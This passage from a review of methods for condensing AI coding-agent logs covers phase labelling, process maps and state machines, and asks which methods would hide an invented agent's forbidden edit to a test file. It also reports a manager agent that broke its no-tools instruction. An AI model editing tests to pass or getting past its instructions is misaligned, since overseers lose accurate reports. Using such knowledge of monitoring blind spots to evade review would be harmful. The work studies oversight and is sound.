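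This example applies the rule to the invented run and the earlier variant that reads the two files in the opposite order. The labels include file names, and only adjacent events are counted. The arrows between the two reading steps score 0.375 in both directions. With a first threshold of 0.5, the method deletes both, which correctly removes the false loop. The arrow from editing dates.py to testing scores 0.75, and the arrow back scores 0.375. If the second threshold is 0.2, the method deletes the return arrow as an exception, although the agent did go from a failed test to another edit. Lowering the first threshold enough to keep this arrow brings back the false loop.

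Frequency is also a poor measure of which events should stay visible. The edit to the test file and the directory listing each happen once per run, so a cutoff based on frequency merges or removes both. The framework allows new measures, so an operator can add one that gives edits to protected files the highest significance. But then someone has to specify in advance which events matter, as with supervised methods.

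*Activity Mining by Global Trace Segmentation* (Günther, Rozinat and van der Aalst, 2009) uses correlation to shorten the log itself. The method compares each event in every trace with a fixed number of events before it. Each comparison adds aⁿ to the score of that pair of event types, where n is the number of events in between and a is a number between 0 and 1, so closer events add more. The two types with the highest score are merged into a cluster, and merging repeats until only one cluster is left. The score between two clusters is the lowest score of any pair with one member from each.

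The user moves a slider to choose how many merges to apply. The method replaces each event with the name of its cluster and collapses consecutive events of the same cluster into one. In the invented run, with a window of two earlier events and a = ½, "test" and "edit" score highest, at 5.5. Successive positions of the slider give these logs:

| Latest merge | Entries in the log (event numbers) | Length |
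|---|---|---|
| test with edit | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5–7, 8, 9–12, 13 | 8 |
| read with the test and edit cluster | 1, 2, 3–12, 13 | 4 |
| list with search | 1–2, 3–12, 13 | 3 |

The first log has eight entries, as many as the hand-written patterns gave, but its seventh entry contains both the second fix and the forbidden edit. At the next position, ten of the 13 events fall into one entry. The method does much better with file names in the labels. After two merges the log again has eight entries, and event 11, an edit to the test file, has its own entry because such edits are rarely close to anything except test runs.

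Günther and colleagues tested the method on a log from ASML, which makes the machines that print computer chips. The log recorded single tests on new machines, and ASML supplied a table that grouped the tests into larger "job steps". The developers of a coding agent could write a similar table for its tools. Such a table is a safer basis for a shortened log than correlations, because adding more runs can't change the groups.

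Like GECCO, the method puts each type of event in only one group. De Leoni and Dündar object to this because they found a page on werk.nl that went with a second page in some sessions and with a third in others, while the second and third were unrelated. They also object that the method ignores time, so it can group visits weeks apart.

### Using frequent patterns as steps

Experts defined the patterns in the previous section. Mannhardt and Tax (2017), in *Unsupervised Event Abstraction using Pattern Abstraction and Local Process Models*, instead used an algorithm to find patterns called local process models in the log. A local process model is a small process model, usually with no more than five types of event, that describes one frequent piece of behaviour and ignores the rest. Unlike a fixed sequence, it can include choices, repetition and events that occur in any order.

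The algorithm starts with very small models and expands them. To score a model, it removes events whose types are not in the model from each trace, then looks for stretches that run through the model from start to finish. The number of events in these stretches is the model's support. Mannhardt and Tax keep the models with the highest support, up to a number the user chooses. They then compare each model with those ranked above it and remove near-duplicates, measuring overlap as the number of event types two models share divided by the number that occur in either. The pattern-matching method developed for expert patterns then replaces each occurrence of the remaining models with a step.

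Mannhardt and Tax tested this on five public logs, using one to five patterns each, and scored the results by the harmonic mean of fitness and precision, which is low if either is low. In what they call preliminary results, abstraction improved this score for three of the five logs. For a log of closed IT problems, precision rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and fitness fell from 0.84 to 0.65, which raised the combined score from 0.65 to 0.74. A single pattern worked best for that log, but a log of hospital patients with sepsis needed five. The best settings varied so much that the method isn't yet fully automatic.

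Mannhardt and Tax's approach to unmatched events is more useful for oversight than these scores. Because frequent patterns can't describe a whole process, they put the events that match no pattern back into the new log. But their own example leaves out two events of type X, even though the pattern doesn't include X. An operator should therefore check that every event in the raw log belongs to some line of the shortened one.

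In the invented run, "edit, then test" is a likely pattern. Without file names, it covers three pairs of events, including the forbidden edit, and the log shrinks to ten entries. With file names, "edit dates.py, then test" covers two pairs and "edit test_dates.py, then test" covers one. If the method keeps only the more frequent pattern, the log has 11 entries and event 11 stays on its own line. Ranking by frequency helps here because common behaviour becomes steps and rare events stay as they were, whereas fuzzy mining with a frequency cutoff does the opposite. The advantage of ranking by frequency disappears if the agent edits test files in most runs, because the algorithm then finds a pattern for that too.

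Later work in *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* includes methods that limit the time, or the number of other events, between the parts of a pattern. Such a limit would stop an algorithm from pairing an edit with a test run much later in the log.

### Cutting at loops in office work

Logs of office workers' computer use resemble agent logs more closely than most business logs do. Both are long sequences in which several tasks and some unrelated actions follow each other with no markers between them. Companies record every click, copied cell and edited field to find routine work that software could take over. *Discovering executable routine specifications from user interaction logs* (2021) describes the usual process. Researchers record the actions, remove irrelevant ones such as misclicks, cut the log into segments, look for routines that recur across segments, and check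 which of them a program could perform.

In *Identifying Candidate Routines for Robotic Process Automation From Unsegmented UI Logs*, Leno, Augusto and colleagues (2020) point out that cutting a log at time gaps assumes people take a break between routines, so they cut at loops instead. An expert first divides the details of each action into context, such as the name of a form field, and data, such as the text typed into it. The method discards the data, because otherwise nearly every action would be unique. It then draws a directly-follows graph and searches for arrows that return to the entry point of a loop.

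In one example, an employee clicks "New Record", fills in a name, a date and a phone number, and clicks "Submit". For the next person, the employee fills in the date and phone number before the name. In the graph of these actions, the arrow from "Submit" back to "New Record" marks the boundary between the two records. The three fields also form a loop because their order changed. The employee can enter this loop at either the name or the date, so the algorithm has to search the graph for an arrow at which to break it.

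This method doesn't depend on how long anything takes, which is a clear advantage for agents. With file names in the labels, the outer loop of the invented run returns from testing to reading dates.py, so the boundary falls between events 7 and 8. This is a reasonable cut, because the agent reread the code after its first fix failed. But the second segment combines the second fix, the forbidden edit and the submission, because the agent changed the test file without reading anything first and so never passed through the loop's entry point again. In office work a loop usually means a new record has begun, but an agent can change its approach without returning to the start.

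Two of the preparatory steps need care. In one, an expert separates context from data, which determines whether file names are kept. An expert looking for routines may well treat file names as data and so lose them. The other step deletes actions that later ones clearly overwrite, such as copying a field immediately before copying another. A similar rule for an agent's log could delete an edit that the agent later reversed. If an agent weakened a test, saw it pass and then restored the file, the reader would not see that the test had been weakened.

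### Groups without names

None of these methods shows what its groups are for, which is the first objection Tax and Sidorova listed to clustering events. Global trace segmentation produces names such as "Cluster 1", and Mannhardt and Tax leave it to someone who knows the work to name their patterns. Names generated automatically from the dominant events are traceable but can be clumsy. For example, one cluster in the building-permit study has a name that joins four activities, from forwarding the application to recording its arrival.

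Researchers have recently tried using language models to find steps. In *LLM-based event abstraction and integration for IoT-sourced logs*, Shirali, Fani Sani and colleagues used GPT-4 to label 146 days of sensor data from the home of a 60-year-old woman, along with records from her phone and wristband. Each time a sensor's state changed, the model received the old and new states and chose an activity, such as starting to watch television. Its accuracy was 0.81 for the home sensors (21 possible labels), 0.97 for the phone (13 labels) and 0.92 for the wristband (three labels).

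The researchers supplied the labels and some examples, so the model chose from known steps rather than discovering new ones. It did worst on changes that matched no activity, and often gave them a familiar label, much as a sequence labeller does with unfamiliar events. When the researchers checked some of the errors, the model's stated reasoning was almost always wrong, so reading it would not have helped anyone correct the label.

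They also asked a 2023 version of GPT-4 to build one combined event log, this time from the correct labels. The true log had 17,165 events. The model produced 15,420, of which 12,741 were correct, or about 74% of the true total. No day matched exactly, mainly because the model merged repeated events. When the researchers removed consecutive repetitions from both logs, a third of the days matched. Newer models would probably score higher, but merging repetitions in an agent's log would hide its repeated attempts at a fix. Shirali and colleagues recommend human oversight where reliability matters.

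Language models can also split a vague type of event into more exact ones. *Disentangling Event Logs With Large Language Models* (Benton, Flokas and Yu, 2025) gives the example of a payroll office whose log has many events called "update correspondence". A model reads the attached message and renames the event to show whether the case is on hold or resolved. Some apparent loops in the process map then disappear, because they came from two different activities with the same name. The researchers, who work at the process-mining company Celonis, also had a model sort admissions in a hospital log into low, medium and high risk. The new map looked more informative, but GPT-4o had written the admission notes for the experiment, so the result is weak evidence of how accurately a model would sort notes written by doctors.

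The same approach could split an agent's "run command" events into more useful types, as long as the model reads the command itself and not the agent's description of it. Errors are easier to catch if a language model names each group once instead of labelling every event. In the building-permit study, ten names would have covered all 832 cases, and a person could have compared them with the heat map in a few minutes. The log would no longer be produced entirely by fixed rules, because a model would name the groups. But fixed rules would still decide which events belong to each group, so a reader who doubted a name could check the events in that group.

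## How do fixed rules turn one agent run into phases?

A programmer repairing software finds the fault, changes the code and checks the change, and these main phases already have accepted names. Researchers who study coding agents have used the names to write rules that assign each action in a run to a phase, so nobody has to interpret unnamed clusters afterwards. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system in detail. It introduces a graph of the run, called Graphectory, and a short string of letters that lists the run's phases in order.

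### A graph of distinct actions

Graphectory draws one node for each distinct combination of action type and arguments in a run. Reading dates.py and reading test_dates.py are therefore two nodes, but reading the same file twice in the same way is one. Each node records its phase, when the agent took the action, whether it succeeded each time and what it returned. The agent's reasoning has no nodes, because Liu and colleagues consider thoughts hard to tell apart and expect that including them would only make the graph bigger. Omitting the reasoning also means that the phases don't draw on what the agent says it is doing.

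Two kinds of edge connect the nodes. A temporal edge leads from each action to the next and is labeled with its position in the run, so two nodes can have several temporal edges between them. A structural edge shows that the target of one action contains the target of another, such as a directory containing a file or a file containing a block of lines.

The invented run has nine nodes and 12 temporal edges. The four test runs share one node, and the two reads of dates.py share another. The two fixes have separate nodes because they insert different text, and the forbidden edit also has its own node. A directly-follows graph only counts the 12 transitions, but Graphectory numbers them, so a reader can follow the edges in order and recover the whole trace.

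Comparing the temporal edges with the structural edges shows how directly an agent searched. In one run, an agent looking for a fault in the Django web framework opened a directory called postgres, returned to its parent and then opened postgresql, which contained the faulty file. The temporal edge from postgres to its parent points the opposite way from the structural edge between them. A program can find such reversals without reading the agent's reasoning.

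Agents often put several shell commands into one tool call, for example to edit a file and then run the tests. Graphectory splits these bundles into separate commands before it builds the graph. Otherwise a single event could belong to two phases, and a bundle that starts with an edit and ends with a test run could be labeled only as an edit.

### The labelling rules

Liu and colleagues use three phases. In localisation, the agent finds the code responsible for the problem. In patching, it changes that code, and in validation, it checks that the change works and breaks nothing else. Actions that fit none of these phases, such as submitting the finished work, count as "general".

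To build a map from actions to phases, two of the authors and GPT-5 independently assigned each type of action one or more phases. The two authors used their own knowledge, tool documentation and command manuals, without consulting language models while labelling. They kept the labels on which all three agreed and met to settle the rest, taking GPT-5's reasoning into account. A language model therefore influenced the rules, but it plays no part in labelling runs, and anyone can inspect the finished map.

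Some actions have only one possible phase, which the algorithm takes directly from the map. For the rest, it checks whether the action involves a test file and whether the agent has already changed the application's code:

| Action | Before the first code change | After the first code change |
|---|---|---|
| Create or edit a test file | localisation | validation |
| Create or edit another file | patching | patching |
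| Search, list or read a test file | localisation | validation |
| Search, list or read another file | localisation | localisation |
| Run a Python script or the tests | localisation | validation |
| Any other action | general | general |

The same test command can therefore belong to two phases. A failing test run before the first code change reproduces the fault and helps the agent find it, while the same test run after the change shows whether the fix worked. The rule for test files follows similar reasoning, since a test written early usually demonstrates the fault and one written later usually checks the fix. Commands that normally display text, such as cat and grep, count as edits if they send their output to a file.

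These guesses about an action's purpose are sensible for most repair runs, but they are based on its order and file name. The published algorithm treats every use of sed, a text-processing command, as an edit, although agents also use sed to print lines. It treats every Python script as a test, although a script can rewrite the application's code. One wrong label can also affect later ones. If an agent prints part of dates.py with sed, the algorithm records a code change and counts every later test run as validation, even though the agent has changed nothing.

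The assigned phase also depends on file names, many of which the agent chooses. If the agent writes a script to reproduce the fault and the algorithm doesn't recognise it as a test file, the algorithm counts creating the script as patching.

A more serious problem for long runs is that the check for an earlier code change never resets. This hardly matters when each run handles one problem, as in the study described below. But if an agent fixes five bugs in one run, its attempts to reproduce the second bug count as validation because it has already changed code for the first. An operator could reset the check whenever a person gives the agent a new instruction.

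### Reading a phase string

Even a graph of 30 nodes takes time to read, so Liu and colleagues also write each run as a string called a Langutory. The letters L, P and V stand for localisation, patching and validation. A subscript gives the number of consecutive actions in the same phase, and the string omits general actions.

The paper's main example compares two runs of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, on the Django problem django-10973. One run used Devstral Small, a model specialised for coding, and the other used DeepSeek-V3. Both solved the problem with almost the same change to client.py. Devstral's string is L₅P₅LPV, and DeepSeek's is L₆P.

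Devstral found the file in four actions and then wrote a test that reproduced the fault. These actions form L₅. It then made three edits and failed twice to make another, which together form P₅. After that, it looked at the file again, edited a different part and ran its test. DeepSeek found the file in six actions, made one edit and submitted the result. Its reasoning covered edge cases, but it never ran a test.

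The strings show that Devstral went back to the code partway through its edits and that DeepSeek did not test its change. The patches don't show either of these things because they are almost identical. The strings show less about how well each agent worked. DeepSeek's string is shorter, but its L₆ includes the detour through the wrong directory. Devstral's V stands for a run of its own test, and neither agent ran the project's existing tests to check that nothing else had broken.

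When the rules label each event, the invented run becomes L₅PVLPV₃. These six symbols cover 12 of the 13 events and correctly show two fixes with a return to the code in between. However, the forbidden edit is inside V₃, because the rules count any change to a test file after the first fix as validation.

### What 4,000 runs showed

Liu and colleagues applied the method to SWE-agent and OpenHands, another open-source coding agent. They ran each agent with four models: DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Devstral Small and Claude Sonnet 4. Each combination of agent and model attempted all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified once. The benchmark consists of real bug reports and requests from 12 software projects. Analyzing all 4,000 runs took less than four minutes, or about 0.06 seconds per run. An earlier study that relied on manual analysis covered 150 of the 500 problems.

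Unresolved runs generally had larger graphs, with more distinct actions and more returns to earlier ones. The differences were statistically significant for most combinations of agent and model, but not for those with Claude Sonnet 4, which read widely and tested its changes repeatedly whether or not it succeeded. Graphs also tended to be larger for problems that take human programmers longer to fix, so a large graph may reflect a hard task rather than a badly conducted run.

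The final phase was more informative. Resolved runs almost always ended in validation, while unresolved ones often ended in localisation or patching. Some unresolved runs had probably hit a limit before finishing, since SWE-agent stopped at $2 per problem and OpenHands after 100 rounds.

The researchers also looked for the longest sequence of phases shared by at least 30% of the runs in each group. For SWE-agent with Devstral, this was L₂PV on the easy problems it resolved, and L₃ followed by four rounds of PV on the hard problems it failed to resolve. Other groups showed almost no difference between resolved and unresolved runs. With Claude Sonnet 4 on problems of medium difficulty, SWE-agent's shared sequence was L₆PVLV in resolved runs and L₇PVLV in unresolved ones. With DeepSeek-R1 on easy problems, it was LPV in both. A phase string can therefore show how an agent worked, but it isn't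 a reliable way for an operator to guess whether the result is correct.

Graphectory can also search for specific kinds of wasted effort. After examining a 15% sample by hand, the researchers defined nine patterns, such as undoing a successful edit or repeatedly viewing overlapping parts of a file. In one run, SWE-agent tried and failed to edit the same file 183 times before reaching its cost limit. A phase string would compress those attempts into one P with a large subscript, which is easy to notice. Repeated views and searches are less clearly wasteful, because Claude Sonnet 4 made more of them than weaker models did but also solved more problems.

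The labels take little compute, so a program can update them while the agent works. Liu and colleagues tested such a monitor on 86 SWE-agent runs with persistent problems, using the three models other than Claude. When the agent repeated a cycle of actions, the monitor removed the latest action from the agent's history and prompted it to choose a decisive next step. The share of runs with such cycles fell from 100% to below 10% for each model, and Devstral's average run length fell from 99.5 to 39.6 steps.

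The share of problems solved rose by 7 to 24 percentage points, but the comparison probably favours the monitor, because a problem counted as solved without the monitor only if the agent solved it in every repeated run that showed the fault. An operator who uses such a monitor should store the removed actions elsewhere to keep a complete record of the run.

None of the four models is among the strongest today. Repetitive runs were not linked to failure for Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest of the four according to the paper, so the link may be weak for current models too. The labelling rules depend less on the model, as long as newer agents use similar tools and the rules can parse their commands.

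### How much shorter the record becomes

*Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) turned the method into a browser tool and measured how much it shortened the same runs. Of the 4,000 attempts, 27 produced empty logs. The logs of the other 3,973 averaged 35,664 lines and about three million characters, while their graphs averaged 34.5 nodes, or about one per 1,000 log lines, and 49.6 edges.

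This figure depends heavily on how each agent formats its log. When both agents used Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent's logs averaged 144,587 lines and OpenHands' averaged 2,004. Yet OpenHands' graphs were larger, at 59.9 nodes against 46.5. Node count is therefore a much better guide to the amount of work than line count.

The graphs are shorter than the logs mostly because they put file contents, test output and the agent's reasoning behind the nodes, where a reader can open them with a click. Merging repeated actions reduced the size of the graphs by only 15% on average. Hiding this text is a safe way to shorten a log because every action remains visible and the full text is still available. Phase strings are even shorter, averaging about eight symbols without the subscripts in Liu and colleagues' study, but they show only the phases.

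The original definition gives each node a single phase, but if an agent runs the same script before and after changing the code, one node belongs to both localisation and validation. In the viewer, Jyu and colleagues give such a node two colours and a separate tab for each time the agent ran the script.

### Other ways to label the same work

Three other systems label coding agents' actions by rule, with different categories and different amounts of context:

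| System | Categories | Context used | Reported agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphectory | 3 phases and "general" | Test file or not; earlier code changes | None |
| AgentLens | 4 stages | Test file or not; which files the agent has edited | 93.8% of 192 actions |
| TraceProbe | 9 action types, 7 effects, 6 phases | Later events, for some effects; the benchmark's correct patch, for one | None |
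| Agent ATO | 4 overlapping tags | None beyond the command or tool | None |

In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied 2,614 OpenHands runs with eight models. Their stages are exploration, implementation, verification and orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). The stage labels are used to calculate a score that compares each run with earlier successful ones.

The labeller applies seven rules in order of priority. The first four assign a stage from the type of tool, and the other three also use the agent's earlier actions. For example, reading a file after editing it counts as verification, because the agent is probably checking its edit. Searching or displaying files from the command line always counts as exploration, so rereading an edited file with `cat` can get a different label from rereading it with the agent's file-reading tool. Using earlier actions still helps.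 When the researchers gave all command-line actions the same stage, 70% to 80% of the states in their reference graphs fell into one category.

To test the rules' labels, five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 actions. Their agreement was very high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.933 on a scale that corrects for chance and where 1 is perfect agreement. At least two thirds of the labellers chose the same stage for 192 of the actions, and the rules chose that stage for 180 of those. When the disagreement was between exploration and verification, Sahoo and colleagues report that people saw verification and the rules chose exploration, which they regard as a cautious error.

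Their detailed results imply the opposite, since at least seven of the 12 errors were exploration that the rules labelled as verification, and at most one was the reverse. This matters for oversight because a log with such errors would overstate how carefully the agent checked its work. If the same error rate held in whole runs, 35 actions would include about two wrong labels. A wrong label in the middle of a phase would split it into three and suggest a change of direction that never happened.

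*What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes TraceProbe, which labels an agent's actions and their effects separately. It gives each entry one of nine action types, such as file read, file write, search or command, and records the action's target. It also gives each entry one of seven effects. A file write has "survived" if it lasts until the end of the run and is "reverted" if a later write to the same file replaces it. Other effects mark actions that failed or that read files irrelevant to the task. TraceProbe also derives a phase from each entry: understand, plan, implement, debug, validate or report.

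These labels suit an overseer better than phases alone. The forbidden edit in the invented run would appear as a file write to test_dates.py that survived. If the agent had weakened the test and later restored it, the first write would still be in the record, marked as reverted. The "justified" label is misleading, though, because an action gets it merely by reading or searching a relevant file or running a validation command. Shu and colleagues stress that the labels don't show whether an action was correct.

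TraceProbe analyzed 2,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Long stretches of searching and reading, with no edits or tests in between, occurred in 56% of failed runs and 41% of resolved ones. They also occurred in 68% of runs on the hardest problems and 34% on the easiest, so part of the gap between failed and resolved runs probably reflects difficulty. As with Graphectory, the pattern is informative about groups of runs but is weak evidence about any single run.

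In 63% of resolved runs, TraceProbe found no validation command among the last five actions that came after the final code change. This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that resolved runs almost always end in validation. The two studies used different agents and models, but their definitions may explain much of the gap. Graphectory counts any Python script after the first code change as validation, and even reading a test file. TraceProbe counts only commands it recognises as validation.

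TraceProbe may also miss tests that pass. It recognised a validation command near the end of about 38% of runs, but found one that passed, at any point, in fewer than 5%. The agents solved between 64% and 78% of the problems, so it seems more likely that the rules overlook many successes than that the tests failed or gave no clear result. Comparing a few dozen labels with the raw logs would show which explanation is right.

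Kawamoto, Higo and Kula, in *A Time-Based Visualization for Agent-Based Codebase Interactions*, use the simplest rules. Their tool, Agent ATO, tags actions as discovery, reading, writing or execution according to the command or tool used. It shows a run as a row of rectangles from left to right, with another row for each tag. Each rectangle covers one model response and all the tool calls that follow from it, so it can have several tags. A graph underneath shows how much text came from the model and how much from the tools.

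The researchers ran the same agent ten times on each of two real software problems. Two of the runs took a similar approach to a photo-album bug, but the timeline showed that the agent ran tests after nearly every edit in one and after none of the edits in the other. In another pair, both runs used many tokens, one because the agent repeatedly reconsidered how to fix the problem and the other because it read large files.

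Agent ATO would tag both the forbidden edit in the invented run and the two fixes as writing, because its tags don't depend on what came before. It also has a rule for short Python scripts that write to files, which Graphectory's published algorithm lacks. Kawamoto and colleagues acknowledge that their rules don't cover every command and that some commands play different roles in different contexts. Still, knowing that an agent wrote to a file is often safer for oversight than using a rule to guess why.

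### Beyond software repair

The same rules can produce different findings on a different set of software repair problems. Shu and colleagues applied their detectors unchanged to 266 Python problems from a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Long stretches of searching appeared in 65% of runs, up from 45% on the first benchmark, and were still linked to failure. For several other patterns, the link with success or failure reversed. For example, repeatedly reading and unsuccessfully editing the same file was linked to failure on the first benchmark but to success on the second.

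The software around the model also affects how often a pattern appears. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 made at least five file changes without first using a planning tool in 50% of runs in Claude Code, but in 0.4% of runs in OpenCode. An operator who switches software could easily mistake such a difference for a change in the agent's habits.

Other kinds of work pose a more basic difficulty. Liu and colleagues define Graphectory broadly enough to cover robots that move between rooms and objects, or scientific work that moves from theories to experiments, but they tested it only on software repair. Jyu and colleagues note that the current tool depends on domain-specific rules. Sahoo and colleagues suggest applying their method to web-browsing and computer-use agents in future work. They cite a study that checks the runs of user-interface agents against earlier successful runs, a method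 that doesn't require agreed phases.

Code repair suits these rules because the first code change is easy to detect and usually changes the purpose of what follows. Some office tasks have a similar turning point. For example, an agent booking a trip probably opens the airline's website before payment to search and after payment to check the booking. A rule could use the payment as Graphectory uses the first code change. But the log must identify the payment, because a record that contains only "click" doesn't distinguish buying a ticket from opening a menu.

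Writing a research report has no such turning point. An agent may read a source, write a paragraph and read the source again, either to check a claim or to look for the next one. The log looks the same either way, and often only the agent's reasoning would show which it was doing. A rule that uses this reasoning to choose a phase would depend on the agent's own account of why it acted.

Rules about effects should be easier to adapt, since an operator could use much the same categories for a coding agent, a travel agent and an office assistant. A program can often tell whether an agent only opened a page, filled in a form, sent a message, spent money or deleted something, even if it can't tell why. Grouping a log by these effects would make the course of the work harder to follow than dividing it into phases, but it would put the actions with consequences on separate lines.

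## What does a process map of many runs show?

A reader can't tell from the log of one run whether that run was unusual. In the invented run, the agent changed a test file after two failed fixes. An operator would want to know whether the agent does this in one run out of 500 or one out of five. With a process map of many runs, a program could mark each line of a shortened log with the share of other runs in which the agent took the same step.

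### A calculator that ran 290 times

Fournier and colleagues wanted to show developers where agents behave differently on identical input. They ran their calculator application 290 times on the formula 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5, which contains each basic operation once. The application had three agents, all using Llama 3.3 70B. The decomposer's job was to break formulas into single operations, and the calculator's was to carry these out with arithmetic tools. The manager coordinated the other two and was instructed to delegate work and not to call tools itself.

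The researchers drew two maps from the log. Heuristic discovery builds a map from the order and frequency of the calls. Causal discovery uses call times to infer which call depends on which, and marks where runs take different branches.

The heuristic map contained a rare call to the tool that evaluates parentheses, although the formula had no parentheses. In the logs, the model had sometimes put them around part of the formula for no apparent reason. The causal map showed that the manager called the arithmetic tools itself in most runs.

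The parenthesis call was rare and seems to have been harmless. The manager's breach of its instructions was so common that a comparison with other runs would have marked it as normal. The researchers recognised it because they knew the manager's job. A map of normal behaviour can therefore point readers to unusual steps, but it can't reveal a common violation to someone who doesn't know the instructions.

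Fournier and colleagues then examined one branch point. After the calculator agent did the division, sometimes it also did the addition and sometimes the manager did. The researchers distinguish decision points, where the developer asked for alternatives, from variation points, where the alternatives arise from the model's unpredictability. To tell which this was, they gave Llama 3.3 70B a description of the branch and asked it to find a matching instruction in the application's specification. It chose the sentence that sets the order of operations, which explains why addition follows division but not why different agents did the addition. The researchers noticed this gap, but a developer who accepted the model's answer would have mistaken unintended variation for a design choice.

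They first gave the manager an explicitly empty list of tools, but it still called some tools. They then made the task description and the manager's instructions stricter, after which only the calculator agent called tools. They checked whether each change had worked by making a new map, which is easier than rereading hundreds of logs.

### How many runs a map needs

A map can leave out a behaviour because there were too few runs. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of all runs, the chance that n independent runs all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Fournier and colleagues require this chance to be below 5%. For a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs, this means 0.99ⁿ < 0.05, or n > ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07, so at least 299 runs are needed.

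| Share of runs with the behaviour | Runs needed to see it at least once, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The 290 calculator runs fall just short of the number in the third row. The shortfall is much larger at the branch point, because only 122 runs reached it. A branch that runs take 1% of the time at that point would have a 29% chance of never appearing in the log.

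A second formula gives the number of runs needed to estimate how often a known branch occurs:

n = Z² · p(1 − p) / E²

Here p is the observed share of runs that take the branch, E is the acceptable margin of error, and Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a margin of five percentage points, the researchers needed 157 runs through the branch point, 35 more than they had. Their figures imply that about 12% of the 122 runs took the less common branch. They estimate that detecting rare branches would have taken 418 further runs of the whole application.

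The first formula also applies when something is missing from a map. If an agent never edits a test file in 299 runs, the operator can be 95% confident that it edits test files in fewer than 1% of runs. This estimate holds only for runs of the same agent on similar work, and an update to the model or its instructions can invalidate it.

Collecting the runs can be expensive. *Semantic Feature Analysis* measured an average cost of $0.22 for a several-minute run of a web-research agent, so 299 runs would cost about $66. If an agent works for hours, few operators would repeat one task hundreds of times just to draw a map, so the runs would have to come from ordinary use, where every task is different.

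### Using a map to change the agent's instructions

So far, researchers have used maps of agent runs mostly to improve agents rather than to oversee them. In *COMPASS*, Dorsch, Henselmann and Harth studied an agent that answers questions about the semiconductor industry from a database of 33,755 linked facts. Its three tools searched for names, described an entry and queried the database. They ran the agent ten times on each of 69 questions, for 690 runs in each round.

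In the first round, the researchers drew separate maps for successful and unsuccessful runs. In unsuccessful runs, the agent more often went straight from a search to a query without looking at how the database was organised (14% against 9%). It then tended to guess at one query after another. The researchers added a description of allowed and restricted actions to the agent's prompt, and told it that it had at most ten action cycles. Premature queries fell from 10% to 5% across all runs.

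However, the agent itself had judged which runs were successful, so the comparison between the maps depended on the agent's own account, even though the maps came from the action log. A run in which the agent confidently gave a wrong answer would have counted as normal, successful behaviour.

In the second round, the researchers also scored each run against a reference answer. They used the F1 score, which is 1 if the agent's query returns exactly the right results and falls with each missing or wrong one. Runs that alternated between exploring the database and querying it scored higher, so the researchers added this advice to the prompt. The F1 scores changed as follows:

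| Links between facts needed to answer | Original prompt | Restricted actions | Alternating phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Two | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Three | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Four | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

Both new prompts did better than the original on all but the hardest questions, where they did worse. Dorsch and colleagues suggest that fixed steps made the agent more reliable but more rigid. The advice about alternating phases improved results over the first new prompt only on the simplest questions, so a pattern that distinguishes good runs from bad ones doesn't necessarily cause the difference. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers tested the prompts on the same 69 questions they had used to derive them.

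*Semantic Feature Analysis* starts with a process map, then uses language models to pick out features of each node's output. A decision tree finds the features that separate good runs from bad ones, and a model writes corrections to the prompt. On GAIA, a set of research questions, the web-research agent's accuracy rose from 70% to between 75% and 79%, depending on the budget. The method is useful to a developer, but a person reading a log would have to trust several models' descriptions of what happened.

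### State machines built from agent runs

The state machines in *Automata from Agent Traces* are directly-follows graphs with a start state. Their construction has three stages:

1. The program arranges the traces in a tree. Runs that begin with the same events share a path and separate where they first differ.
2. It merges all points in the tree that follow the same type of event. However many runs there are, the result has one state for each type of event plus the start state.
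3. It deletes any transition that occurs only once in all the runs, unless it is the only way out of its state.

By itself, the invented run produces a tree of 14 points in a single line. Merging these points leaves seven states, because the run has six types of event.

The third stage deletes rare transitions from the map, which can make an unusual run easier to find. Suppose an operator has 200 runs, edits to source and test files are separate event types, and only the invented run edits a test file. The transition from a test run to a test-file edit occurs once, so the program deletes it. The map then no longer shows how the agent got to the forbidden edit, but a program that replays the invented run on the map can't get past event 11. If a second run contains the same transition, the program keeps it and both runs replay to the end, so a replay check alone would miss an edit made in only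 1% of the runs.

The researchers built state machines for 12 public datasets, using 80% of the runs for construction and 20% for testing. The machines could replay almost all of the events in the test runs, and they rejected at least 99.9% of real runs whose events had been shuffled. They were less sensitive to missing events, rejecting between 61% and 98% of runs with one event deleted, depending on the dataset. A skipped check can look normal on the map if the steps before and after it also occur next to each other elsewhere. In the invented run, removing event 5, the test before the first fix, leaves a read directly before an edit, as in events 8 and 9.

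The researchers tested on eight datasets whether a state machine helps a language model predict the agent's next event, and compared it with Agent Workflow Memory, which supplies typical sequences from successful runs. They also trained classifiers to predict failure from the state machine, using features such as how often a run visits each state and how many errors occur there. The last column gives the chance that the classifier rates a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the safety test, the classifier separates unsafe runs from safe ones.

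| Kind of task (dataset) | States | Next event correct with state machine | With workflow memory | Failure prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing (WebArena) | 25 | 81.2% | 65.5% | 0.90 |
| Software repair (SWE-agent) | 25 | 70.5% | 67.7% | 0.80 |
| Software repair (SWE-smith) | 10 | 100.0% | 74.7% | 0.70 |
| Desktop computer use (OSWorld) | 27 | 70.7% | 55.0% | 0.77 |
| Airline customer service (tau2-bench) | 18 | 57.3% | 56.5% | 0.86 |
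| Retail customer service (tau2-bench) | 19 | 65.1% | 52.9% | 0.78 |
| Telecom customer service (tau2-bench) | 43 | 45.6% | 28.5% | 0.94 |
| Safety test (ATBench) | 15 | 62.5% | 47.8% | 0.89 |

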